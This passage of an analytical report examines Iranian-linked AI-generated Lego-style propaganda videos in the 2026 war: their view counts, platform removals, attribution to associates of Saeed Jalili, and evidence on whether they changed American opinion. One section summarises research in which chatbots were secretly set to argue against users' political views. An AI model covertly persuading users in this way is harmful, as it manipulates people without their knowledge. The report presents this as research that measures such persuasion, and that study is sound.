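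RRM Canada calls the 83 million "users" in one place and "total views" in another. "Views" is more likely, because platforms display view counts but not the number of different people watching. If the average viewer watched four times, 83 million views would come from about 21 million people. Repeat viewing on that scale is plausible, because Explosive Media released more than a dozen videos in the first weeks of the war and people who enjoyed one probably looked for others. By December, Gooya News was giving Persian readers only the "users" version, saying that 83 million users had seen at least one of the videos.

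The 200 million figure has less evidence to support it. RRM Canada gives a good reason to think 83 million is too low: platforms often removed the videos, presumably before anyone could record all their views. But it doesn't explain why the total should be 200 million rather than 100 or 300 million, and the endnotes in the printed version give no calculation. If 200 million is right, nearly three in five viewers saw only copies that RRM Canada had not counted.

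The videos got more views on TikTok than on any other platform. RRM Canada's breakdown also lists Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, but not X or Telegram. If the total covers only those four platforms, it leaves out views on X, where Iranian embassies posted.

About 4 million of the views, or 4.38 percent, came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. RRM Canada concludes that the two countries' state media helped launch the first video but did little to keep the series spreading. The percentage probably understates official help, since it would not count posts by an Iranian embassy in Pretoria, or by people abroad who found a video through Iranian state media and shared it. Still, official accounts would have needed more than eleven times that share to produce half the views.

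### Larger figures for other material

Journalists and officials also quoted much larger numbers during the war. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, covers two groups of pro-Iranian accounts on X in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (2026), by ISD analysts Sikora and Bodnar, counts views for Iran's official accounts. Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, published *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*. The White House published a figure for its own videos.

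| Who counted | Figure | What it covers | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM Canada | At least 83 million users or views | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | March |
| ISD | More than 1.1 billion views | All posts by two networks on X | 28 February to 27 March |
| Cyabra | More than 145 million views | Deepfakes and fake war footage on four platforms | 28 February to 23 March |
| Sikora and Bodnar | 896 million views | All posts by about 150 official Iranian accounts on X | 28 February to 18 April |
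| White House | More than 2 billion impressions | Its own war videos | "The past few days" in March |

The two networks ISD studied each had only about 20 accounts at any one time. Most of the accounts posed as news services, and others as parodies or as the US military. One network got 772 million views and the other 370 million. Their most popular posts included a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz and a false rumour that Netanyahu was dead, each with more than 16 million views. Lego-style clips appear in the study only as one kind of viral video that the smaller network reposted. ISD found no proof that a government ran either network and could not tell whether the owners wanted money or political influence.

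RRM Canada nevertheless cites ISD's figure as an estimate for "Iran's broader AI-driven operations". This description attributes the networks to Iran, which ISD did not do. It also implies that AI produced everything the networks posted, even though some of it, such as a list of ships, didn't require AI.

Cyabra studied a different genre of AI-generated video, which showed burning American aircraft carriers, flag-draped coffins, and children weeping for parents in the US military. The company doesn't mention Lego, and the first of its two investigations ended on 7 March, the day Explosive Media's series probably began. It is also unclear how Cyabra reached its total of 145 million. The first investigation found 18 million "potential views" and the second 40 million, which add up to 58 million. The company may have included views that neither subtotal covers, but it does not say so.

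The African Mirror's *Iran’s AI memes are reaching people who don’t follow the news*, reprinted from The Conversation, credits the Lego and rap campaign with "billions of views" but cites no source. That is at least 24 times RRM Canada's minimum. The figure may cover all pro-Iranian posts.

Some counts are far smaller. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, studied 19 accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. It estimated that 293,666 users had viewed the accounts' most successful group of posts, which played on American divisions over the war. The researchers chose the accounts because they behaved like earlier Iranian ones, but did not claim to have shown that Iran ran them.

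### The White House's own videos

In early March the White House began posting short films that mixed real footage of strikes with entertainment. One starts with a scene from the video game Call of Duty, then cuts to jets leaving an aircraft carrier and targets exploding in slow motion. The Irish Times' *Call of Duty and Top Gun memes* (2026) describes a kill score from the game and a deep-voiced narrator who says, "We're winning this fight." Another, "Justice the American Way", combines clips from *Iron Man*, *Gladiator* and *Top Gun*. Others pair explosions with home runs and football tackles.

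*White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war* (Landers, 2026) reports that "Justice the American Way" got more than 64 million views on X in two weeks. The Call of Duty video got more than 50 million before it was taken down. Official accounts and Trump's supporters helped spread them.

The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the videos had generated more than 2 billion impressions in a few days. According to The Daily Beast, an unnamed official later told Politico that the number was more than 3 billion in four days. Nobody outside the White House has audited either claim. Reaching 2 billion would take 31 videos as popular as "Justice the American Way". The White House could have reached that number by adding up impressions from every platform and every repost, but then the same person might be counted dozens of times.

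The 2 billion figure was also distorted in retelling. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* presents it as the reach of AI-generated content, but the videos it describes are mostly strike footage, games, films and sport, which an editor could have combined without AI.

The White House's figure is 24 times RRM Canada's, but it counts impressions, so the White House's videos didn't necessarily have 24 times the audience. The National (2026) reports, without giving numbers, that Explosive Media's videos drew significantly more shares and engagement than the White House's. That could be true even if fewer people saw them.

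American officials kept using this style after the spring. When the ceasefire collapsed in July, Trump posted several videos of explosions across Iran, according to Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026).

### From state media to American phones

Within 12 hours of the release of Explosive Media's first Lego-style video on 7 March, official accounts belonging to the Russian state broadcaster RT and to Iran Radio PS were promoting it on X. A news site affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards also helped spread the group's work, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Once the videos had found an audience, the group opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and several other services. It also put its songs on Spotify and SoundCloud.

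Iran's embassies gave the videos a second official outlet. ThePrint reports that one embassy posted a Lego animation of Iranian forces chasing an American pilot. Many embassies had dropped diplomatic language for jokes, and they built on one another's jokes. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa answered that the key was under the flowerpot. The Zimbabwe embassy's post got 6.9 million views.

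Sikora and Bodnar compared the official accounts' first 50 days of war with the 50 days before. Views rose from 55 million to 896 million. The accounts posted almost four times as often, but average views per post still rose from about 5,200 to about 22,400. Some of that growth would have happened whatever the embassies posted, because the war had people looking for news of Iran. But the embassy in South Africa went from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000, and the analysts argue that the war alone can't explain gains of this size.

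The embassies' most viewed post, with 24.1 million views, was an AI-generated video of Jesus knocking Trump into a pit of fire, not a Lego-style video. The embassy in Tajikistan posted it after Trump shared a picture of himself as Jesus. Posts from official accounts got 896 million views in all and seem to have been seen far more often than the Lego-style videos. This casts doubt on RRM Canada's claim that the Lego-style videos were the most viewed operation of the year. The comparison is loose, though, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen.

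Most viewers probably found the Lego videos through people with no tie to Iran. According to RTÉ, the videos spread organically because the war was unpopular in the United States and elsewhere. RRM Canada quotes a view that humour reached "politically uninvested people who otherwise wouldn't have engaged with war-related content". Influencers also recommended the videos, including an American TikTok user who called them "shockingly accurate".

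Journalists carried the videos to still more people, often while criticising them. GB News, a right-wing British channel, posted one on TikTok with a caption calling it Iranian state propaganda. The post drew many views, which spread Iran's film along with the warning. The White House welcomed similar coverage of its own war videos. When the American network MS NOW showed one in a discussion with a former adviser to George W. Bush, Trump's communications director thanked the network "for playing our videos", according to Mediaite's *Trump White House Thanks MS NOW for Amplifying Its Iran War Videos*. It is hard for editors to explain why a video matters without showing any of it.

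RRM Canada found a growing number of people making similar Lego-style videos. Iranian embassies also reposted work by outsiders. On 16 April, Iran's embassy in South Africa shared a video called "Puppet Strings" and praised it as a "Masterpiece by PersiaBoi", another maker of such films. Any total for "the Lego videos" therefore depends on whose videos are included. RRM Canada's figure seems to cover only Explosive Media's.

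### YouTube closes the channel

On 10 April Explosive Media wrote on X that YouTube had taken its channel down "again" for violent content (Combs, 2026, *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*). The group asked whether Lego-style animations were "actually violent". But YouTube told Middle East Eye that it had closed the channel for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams (*YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos*).

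According to The Star's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026), YouTube also told the news agency AFP that the suspension dated from 27 March. That was two weeks before the group complained. The word "again" suggests that YouTube acted more than once. It may have suspended the channel in March and rejected an appeal in April, or the group may have opened a second channel.

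It's not clear what the group did wrong. YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* cover, among other things, content whose main purpose is to trick people into leaving for another site. The National lists misleading thumbnails, comment spam and unauthorised use of other people's material as possible breaches. It also describes an appeal for cryptocurrency, but the group posted that on Telegram on 15 April, too late to have caused the suspension in March. YouTube did not say that it had closed the channel for spreading Iranian propaganda.

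Iran's foreign ministry used the closure to portray the United States as a censor. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, complained that the land of Pixar and Disney had shut down an "independent" animation channel, according to *'Slopaganda'* (2026), by Eurovision News Spotlight, a network of European public broadcasters. His own government was keeping most Iranians offline at the time.

Instagram also blocked the group on 9 April. Combs reports that the account came back within hours, but AFP reports that Instagram removed it and that the group had a second account under the same name. Instagram's parent company, Meta, did not answer AFP's questions. In mid-April the group was still posting on X, TikTok and Telegram, and other users were still uploading its videos to YouTube. ISD also saw new accounts appear in the two networks on X as the company removed old ones.

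At the end of July, X suspended the Persian and other accounts of Tasnim, a state news agency that had shared the videos, according to Petrov (2026), in *Принадлежащая Маску соцсеть X заблокировала аккаунты иранского агентства Tasnim*. In its notice on the accounts, X said only that it suspends accounts that break its rules.

The series continued despite all this. The Jerusalem Post reported new videos in July, and Press TV was still promoting the group in December.

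### The borders that remained

The removals count against Al-Marashi's argument that generated video crosses an enemy's borders in ways that older media could not, because a handful of mostly American companies could decide whether the videos stayed up. Britain had no such power over Lord Haw-Haw's broadcasts, which came from a station in Germany and reached about two-thirds of British adults at least occasionally. Copies of the videos survived the closure of Explosive Media's channel because other people had saved and reuploaded them, which they could have done with any video, generated or not.

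The National concluded in mid-April that most Iranians had probably not seen Explosive Media's videos. Iran's wartime internet shutdown had cut off 99 percent of the country, and even before the war, Iranians needed special software to get around the state's block on X. The videos were also in English, so Iranians were not the main audience. But state television broadcast "Narrative of Victory", so television was the easiest way for Iranians without internet access to see a Lego-style video.

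The videos reached foreigners mainly through social media, which had carried war propaganda for more than a decade before AI models could make a short film. X's "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user, repeatedly showed ISD's analysts posts from accounts they were studying.

### What AI added to the spread

Other posts from the same weeks reached large audiences without AI. "Justice the American Way" used old film clips, and a post by the embassy in Zimbabwe was only four words long.

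AI probably did more to increase the number of suitable videos available while a subject was in the news. In April, after the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports, a German comedian known as Snicklink used AI to make Trump sing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of the 1980s hit "Voyage, voyage". Without AI he would have needed an impressionist and either an actor or an animator. Iran's embassy in South Africa reposted the video, which Iran had not made, and got 8.8 million views. Snicklink responded with another clip, in which Trump complains, "You people are not supposed to publish my video."

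Iran did not control the supply of these videos. Its embassy in Tajikistan posted an AI-generated video about Epstein and Trump that came from an account selling merchandise. Google's detection tool found Google's watermark throughout the video, so the maker had used Google's AI for at least part of it. Makers who rely on such services can lose access to them, as well as to the platforms where they post.

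The clearest sign that AI helped Explosive Media itself work quickly is a film from mid-April. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had recited a prayer on stage that was really a passage from *Pulp Fiction*. Eurovision News Spotlight reports that the group released a Lego version about a day later, which fits the group's claim that it needs 24 hours to make a two-minute video. This is better evidence of its speed than the ceasefire film, because the group could hardly have prepared for Hegseth's choice of prayer. A conventional animation of similar polish, with its own song, would probably have come out after most people had stopped talking about the prayer.

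## Who stood behind the videos and whether Iran could deny it

Explosive Media never hid that it was Iranian or that it wanted Iran to win, but it disputed having ties to the Iranian state. Its account of those ties changed several times during 2026.

### From "totally independent" to a "customer"

In March, outsiders had little evidence of who made the videos. Graphika traced a viral video of the toy Trump to the group's Telegram channel, according to Particle.news' *Pro-Iran AI Videos Cast Trump and Netanyahu as Lego Figures*. Snopes found that the first account to share the clip claimed to have made it and showed a location in Iran, but found no verified tie to state media.

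At the start of April the New Yorker published its email interview with a representative, who called the group "totally independent" and a "student-led media team". HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, criticised the magazine for not challenging those descriptions. The representative also denied that the government, the military or state television had any role, according to Método Viral's *AI and Lego*. When a fact-checker pressed him, he asked whether the checker could prove having "no connection to Jennifer Lawrence". Nobody can prove the absence of every tie, but the group did not publish its accounts, which it could have done without naming anyone.

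Mr Explosive first denied to the BBC that he worked for the government, then agreed that it was a "customer", which he had never confirmed in public before. In earlier Instagram messages, he had told the reporters that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. He said it was "honourable to work for the homeland".

Soon afterwards the group gave Al Jazeera a narrower account. It said that media outlets, "including some state-affiliated ones", bought films it had already finished. "This way, our independence is fully preserved," the spokesman said. That does not fit the Instagram messages, because a commission comes before the work. The group may have made some films to order and sold others after finishing them. Where the accounts conflict, the messages to the BBC deserve more weight, because the group gained nothing by admitting to official commissions.

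Other statements from that month were flat denials. After an Associated Press journalist argued that the videos' sophistication suggested government involvement, the group replied on X, "We've told you — and other journalists — multiple times that we are independent" (Prager, 2026, *Iran Blasts YouTube Ban on Lego Mockery Videos*).

On 13 April Iran's foreign ministry used the same word when it protested against YouTube's closure of the channel. Its spokesman would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true, so his statement is poor evidence that the group was independent. It does show that the government valued the group enough to defend it in public.

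On 30 November Mr Explosive told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that the group was independent and that the government did not run it. Gooya News repeated the "customer" remark in its report on the interview. Both statements can be true, since a company can sell to a government without taking orders from it. But viewers of the CGTN interview alone would not have learned that the government was paying.

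### Four links to Saeed Jalili

RRM Canada conducted the most detailed outside investigation and concluded that Explosive Media was "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, a hardline politician and former nuclear negotiator who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. RRM Canada's argument has four links, all concerning one man.

The presenter appears in more than twenty of the Persian-language videos on the group's Telegram channel, starting with its earliest posts in June 2025. This link is strong because the group published the videos itself and he appears too often for it to be a coincidence. RRM Canada infers that he was probably involved in production. He may well have been, but presenting the news in Persian is different work from making Lego-style raps in English.

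A Lego-style video posted on Instagram on 17 March 2026 listed as a collaborator a man who, in RRM Canada's words, "strongly resembles" the presenter. Instagram adds a collaborator only if that person accepts, so he must have agreed to share the credit. This is the only link between him and the Lego-style series. RRM Canada's endnote attributes the post to a third account, which is listed as a collaborator alongside the man and Explosive Media. The caption begins "Iran has just dropped another Lego video", which sounds more like someone passing on news than a film-maker presenting his work. The shared credit therefore shows that he was willing to be associated with the video, but not that he made it.

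The man worked on the social media team for Jalili's unsuccessful presidential campaign in June 2024, and he kept appearing on Jalili's official Telegram and Instagram accounts afterwards. RRM Canada cites posts from the time, including one on Instagram in which it recognises the presenter. This is good evidence that he knew Jalili's staff and shared their politics. But he had finished the campaign a year before the group opened its accounts, and may have moved on to another job by then.

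RRM Canada writes that in June 2025 the man appeared on a Telegram account of Jalili's and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. It infers that Jalili or his associates probably agreed to this. If so, this is the most important link, because it connects Jalili's operation directly to the outlet when it launched. It is also the worst documented, because the two posts in the endnote date from 22 December 2024 and 15 January 2025, five months or more before the group's Telegram and Instagram accounts existed.

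The Canadians may have cited the wrong posts, or the dates may be right and Explosive Media may be older than they think, as the BBC's dating of its first videos also suggests. Either way, their report needs correcting before anyone relies on this link.

All four links run through the same man, so they corroborate one another less than independent links would. The case also depends heavily on recognising a face, though RRM Canada matched it in more than one place. There is fairly good evidence that one of the group's regular presenters came from Jalili's media team. RRM Canada goes too far in its summary when it claims to have "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state. Jalili lost the election, so even a firm tie to him would not connect the operation to the president's government, although his seat on the council makes him a state official.

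### What the state did for the group

Officials could have had several kinds of relationship with Explosive Media, and writers on the subject often run them together. The table separates them.

| Relationship | What officials do | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerating | Let the group work and stay online | The "journalist internet" that Mr Explosive told the BBC he had from the government | Very strong |
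| Buying | Pay for finished films | The spokesman's statement to Al Jazeera | Strong |
| Commissioning | Ask for particular work and pay for it | His Instagram messages to the BBC | Fairly strong, though he named no films |
| Directing | Decide what the group says and when | The links to Jalili, at most | Weak |

RTÉ called the group's links to the state unclear, but argued that the authorities would have shut it down by then if they had not supported it. This is a convincing argument that the state tolerated the group, but it leaves open who chose the jokes. Iran had cut almost everyone else off from the internet, and the authorities could not have missed a group that published abroad every few days.

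Officials may not have needed to choose them. The group agreed with the government about the war, took its money and depended on it for a connection, so it had good reason to guess what officials would like. The makers also seem to have censored themselves. Thoma reports that when a Greek activist asked them in July what they disliked about their government, they replied, "We don't discuss our country's internal criticisms with foreign audiences."

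Some journalists were more definite. The Jerusalem Post called Explosive Media "IRGC-linked" in July, in an article that also quotes the activist Laura Loomer blaming the Revolutionary Guards for the videos. There is little public evidence for that label. Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Guards, reposted the group's work, but Russian state media did too, so reposting alone doesn't show who made the videos. The Canadian evidence concerns Jalili and his staff.

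### The man in Milwaukee

On 18 July the New York Post reported that a former nurse in Milwaukee was making viral Lego-style videos that praised Iran. The story changed as other outlets repeated it. NEWSru.co.il reported in its headline that an American nurse had made Iran's Lego-style propaganda. The Israeli site Mako ran a similar headline, but its article called him one of the makers and said he posted the films on his own account, where he described himself as a "Lego journalist". He had between 160,000 and 180,000 followers, mostly on Instagram and TikTok.

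In April, the man had told the Russian broadcaster RT that he made the videos. But "the videos" could mean his own films or the whole genre, and several people were working in it by then. That month, Al Jazeera had listed his account and Explosive Media as separate creators. He was living in Wisconsin, while Explosive Media told the Associated Press that it produced and uploaded its films inside Iran.

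Similarities between Explosive Media's films and those of the man in Milwaukee complicate this. After Senator Lindsey Graham died in July, Explosive Media released a video in which a medic ticks "Lindsey" off a list on which the next name is "Laura". The man in Milwaukee also posted a film celebrating Graham's death, with a song that called the senator first on the list, and another film that put Laura Loomer in a sniper's crosshairs. Loomer said that Explosive Media had published a film called "Bullseye Loomer". The overlap suggests that one maker was copying the other or that they were sharing material. Most likely, though, he made similar videos and had no part in producing Explosive Media's. Even if the two did cooperate in July, that would not make him the author of a series that had begun in Tehran four months earlier.

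The mistake was easy to make because the style no longer showed who had made a video. Viewers could once learn to recognise a cartoonist's style, but anyone can ask an AI model for toy figures, a rap and a burning White House. Thoma mentions a Greek group that borrowed the look to campaign against the American naval base at Souda Bay in Crete. Imitators like these can mislead people about Tehran's role. People who hear that a nurse in Wisconsin made "the Iranian Lego videos" may decide that Tehran had nothing to do with any of them, while those who know that Tehran was a customer of Explosive Media may take the nurse for a paid agent. None of these reports shows that he was.

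### Grey propaganda with an Iranian flag on it

Explosive Media's videos are grey propaganda, though close to white. They would be white if the state had declared itself the source. Black propaganda pretends to come from someone else, as Sefton Delmer's false German stations did, but Explosive Media presented itself as an Iranian outlet. It was unclear whether volunteers, contractors or government staff made the videos.

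A film could also change category when others reposted it. When an Iranian embassy posted one, the state was openly endorsing it, whoever had made it. GB News credited Iranian state television in the caption on its copy, so a grey film reached its viewers as white propaganda. The Milwaukee videos came from a man who published them on his own account, and if he had no sponsor, they had no hidden source.

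The films might have been more persuasive if their makers had also hidden their country. Marc Owen Jones told Al Jazeera that the themes would have resonated even more with Western audiences if the films had not come from Iran, which those audiences had learned to distrust. But a group posing as Americans would have risked exposure and given up the appeal of the underdog answering back.

### Why deny what few people doubt?

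States have traditionally wanted covert operations to be plausibly deniable, meaning that outsiders can't see who is responsible and the sponsor won't admit it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that such secrecy has become even less credible with changes in technology and the media and the rise of special forces and private military companies. Leaders still use covert action, but they have embraced "implausible deniability", in which people can see who is responsible and the sponsor still won't admit it. Cormac and Aldrich therefore define covert action as "unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others", which does not require anyone to be fooled.

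A denial that nobody believes can still be useful because official confirmation has consequences that knowledge alone doesn't. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew, but as long as Moscow didn't admit it, Washington could avoid public pressure to retaliate against the Soviet Union. *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of Cormac and Aldrich's argument, stresses that states have historically gone unpunished for this kind of operation.

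In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) accepts that better attribution has helped NATO respond collectively to Russia, but argues that the Kremlin has adapted by exploiting the ambiguity of attacks that others can identify but it won't acknowledge. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) argues that governments use covert action to influence the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences they depend on for power. If Duffield is right, whether a foreign government believes a denial may be secondary.

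Much of this fits Explosive Media poorly. Its videos appeared when the United States was already openly at war with Iran and bombing it, so admitting to them would hardly have made matters worse. Iran therefore had less to gain from denial than the Soviet Union had in 1950.

Iran still benefited from the group's claim to be independent. The foreign ministry could accuse YouTube of silencing an independent animator, which would have sounded absurd if the videos had come from a government department. Officials could share the popular films and stay silent about the depiction of Netanyahu drinking blood. The clearest case is the Graham video, in which Explosive Media implied, without evidence, that Iran had killed a US senator. The caption was "Who's next?" If the foreign ministry had published the same words, they would have been a threat by one state against another's citizens. Because they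 came from a group that called itself independent, they could still frighten Loomer without any official having to defend them.

This argument can make a denial look like proof of guilt, but a truly independent group would also say it was independent. Cormac and Aldrich explain why a sponsor might deny its role, but they don't help establish whether Iran was behind the films. For Explosive Media, the best evidence of a sponsor came from the group's own spokesman.

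### What good production no longer reveals

Investigators used to find clues to the source of propaganda in its quality. Herz, for example, thought the four-colour printing of a supposedly German leaflet revealed that the Allies had made it. Mahsa Alimardani reasoned similarly when she told McNeil that the sophistication of the Lego-style videos and their makers' internet access indicated ties to government offices.

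AI has weakened the first half of her argument. Darren Linvill told RTÉ that only a few years earlier, such content would have taken "a minimum of weeks" to produce. When animation needed that much time and skilled labour, a steady supply of it suggested a sponsor with money. Explosive Media said that it had ten people or fewer, and the man in Milwaukee apparently attracted a large following without a studio. A ministry, a few students or one enthusiast can now make a polished film, so polish is weak evidence of who made it.

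The second half of her argument still holds, because AI didn't help anyone in Tehran get past the shutdown. The other useful evidence was also ordinary, and no one had to identify the AI model behind the videos to find it. RRM Canada relied on a face, a tag, an old campaign job and a recommendation from a politician's account, and the BBC got its admission by asking again.

The Canadians were also lucky that Explosive Media had spent months publishing little-watched clips of real people. They recognised the presenter by comparing the face in those clips with pictures on Jalili's account. They could not have done this if the group had used only toy figures from the start.

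## Whether the videos changed anyone's mind

Explosive Media said in its videos that Iran had "won the propaganda war", and RRM Canada used the phrase in the title of its study. Some outside writers nearly agreed. The NUS Middle East Institute cited the Lego clips as proof that a state with few resources can win such a war.

People who say the videos worked may mean that many people saw them, that viewers liked them, that they changed viewers' opinions, or that they changed what governments did. Writers often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

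Many people saw the videos, though the total of 83 million is probably a count of views, not viewers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence, writes that the videos received tens of thousands of likes. For all posts by Iran's official accounts on X, she gives 22 million likes on roughly 900 million views, or about one like for every 40 views. She also gives 76 million shares, more than three for every like. People usually like posts more often than they share them, so one of those figures may be wrong. Even accurate figures wouldn't show that the videos changed minds, because a like can come from a supporter in Tehran, a bot or an American who had opposed the war all along.

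Nobody appears to have published an experiment or a panel study on the Lego-style videos by early December 2026. In an experiment, researchers would show a video to some randomly chosen people and something unrelated to others, then compare their opinions. In a panel study, they would question the same people before and after the videos spread. The BBC's 1940 survey, though flawed, compared the beliefs of people who listened to Lord Haw-Haw with those of people who didn't. There has been no equivalent survey of Explosive Media's audience. The only available evidence is polling about the war and experiments on other kinds of persuasion.

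### American opinion before and after 7 March

Most Americans opposed the war before Explosive Media's Lego-style series began, probably on 7 March. PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reports a Marist survey of 1,591 adults from 2 to 4 March, in which 56 percent opposed US military action and 44 percent supported it. Support had been fairly steady since January, before the attacks.

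If the videos turned many more people against the war, opposition should have grown as they spread. Shepard and Daniller (2026), in *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran*, found that 61 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict in the third week of March, and 59 percent thought using force had been the wrong decision. A month later, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans remain critical of Trump administration’s approach to Iran* (2026), the figures were 62 and 59 percent. Guskin (2026) reports a similarly small change in Reuters/Ipsos polls in March, when disapproval of the strikes rose from 59 to 61 percent in a week.

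One answer did change between the two Pew surveys. The share who thought the military action was going badly rose from 45 to 51 percent. Explosive Media's videos repeatedly showed American defeats, so they could have contributed. But people could also learn from ordinary news that the Strait of Hormuz was closed and that the war had outlasted the four to six weeks the White House predicted.

Later polls were worse for the president. In July, two-thirds of Americans said the war had not been worthwhile (Ynetnews, *Americans turn against Iran war*, 2026). After the November elections, 71 percent wanted Congress to pass legislation ending it (Lange, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*, 2026), as did 51 percent of Republicans (DeCamp, *Poll*, 2026). The questions differed, so these numbers don't form a single trend, but opposition had not faded.

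Americans had other reasons to oppose the war. In late March about seven in ten were very or extremely concerned about fuel prices, according to WDEF's *Fewer Americans have confidence in Trump on Iran decisions than last year* (2026), and majorities worried about casualties. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait just before the Marist survey. Confidence in Trump's decisions on Iran was already low in August 2025, at 44 percent, and had fallen to about a third by March. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* notes that approval of the war had been below 40 percent since the first strikes, whereas other recent wars began with much more support.

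A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that Iran's messaging worked better than America's. In the same discussion it cites polls showing opposition to the war, but it gives no evidence linking the two.

The videos could have contributed to the age gap among Republicans, but so could views of Israel that predate the war. In March, only 49 percent of Republicans under 30 approved of Trump's handling of the war, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and older. The videos did best on TikTok, which young people use more. However, a 2025 Pew survey had already found that half of Republicans under 50 viewed Israel unfavourably, so younger Republicans had reason to dislike a war fought alongside Israel whether or not they saw the videos.

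The polls can't rule out a small effect either. If 20 million American adults watched at least one video and one in fifty of them turned against the war as a result, that would be 400,000 people, or about 0.15 percent of American adults. Pew could not have detected a change that small with samples of 3,500 and 5,100.

### A chatbot against champion debaters

Researchers know much more about AI systems that argue with people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

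The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took a minute and a half to write them. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

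In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the policy conversations.

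### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments were paid to have a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly set some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

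Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted support by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation shifted it by the equivalent of 21.

The covert argument had a small effect partly because four in ten of the people assigned to it never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to make the subject more likely to come up. But the effect was still small among people who did receive the argument, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The covert chatbot usually wrote a few sentences about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open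 one. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it.

### From a conversation to a two-minute cartoon

The 21-point figure does not apply to the Lego-style videos. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, while everyone who watches "L.O.S.E.R." gets the same song. In the debating study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A two-minute rap has room for roughly as many words as one or two of the AI's replies, and many of those words are insults. The study's participants had also agreed to pay attention, whereas someone scrolling through TikTok can leave after three seconds. The participants were also not hearing from a country at war with their own.

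The 1-point figure does not fit either, because Explosive Media made political messages that people chose to watch and share, which the covert chatbot could not do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in influencing a mass audience. A weak message that reaches tens of millions of people could change more minds than a strong one that reaches a few thousand, but nobody has measured how persuasive these videos were.

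Studies suggest that video is probably not much more persuasive than text. *Let's Get Reel*, a survey experiment on foreign policy, found that AI-generated video shifted people's preferences no more than a long plain text did, and slightly less than text with pictures. In two experiments with 7,609 Americans, published in 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared political videos with written versions of the same material. Video made people more likely to believe that an event had happened, an advantage that an obvious cartoon would lack, but it was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes.

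Research on satire offers a little more support for the idea that the videos changed opinions. In 2006 Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris reported that students who watched jokes about George W. Bush and John Kerry on *The Daily Show* rated both men lower afterwards. If Explosive Media's videos have the same effect, they could lower viewers' opinions of Trump without changing anyone's view of the war. But those students were watching a popular American comedian, and the researchers measured their opinions soon after the clip.

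People also interpret jokes to fit what they already think. Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of the comedian Stephen Colbert playing a conservative commentator. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. A toy Trump with his trousers on fire is harder to misread, so his supporters would probably just dismiss it.

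The Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that familiar emotional cues make viewers receptive before they start to judge a video's politics. A 2007 experiment by Robin Nabi and colleagues partly supports this. People mentally argued less with a funny message, but they also discounted it as just a joke. These reactions have opposite effects on persuasion, and the study can't show which would be stronger for a wartime enemy's video.

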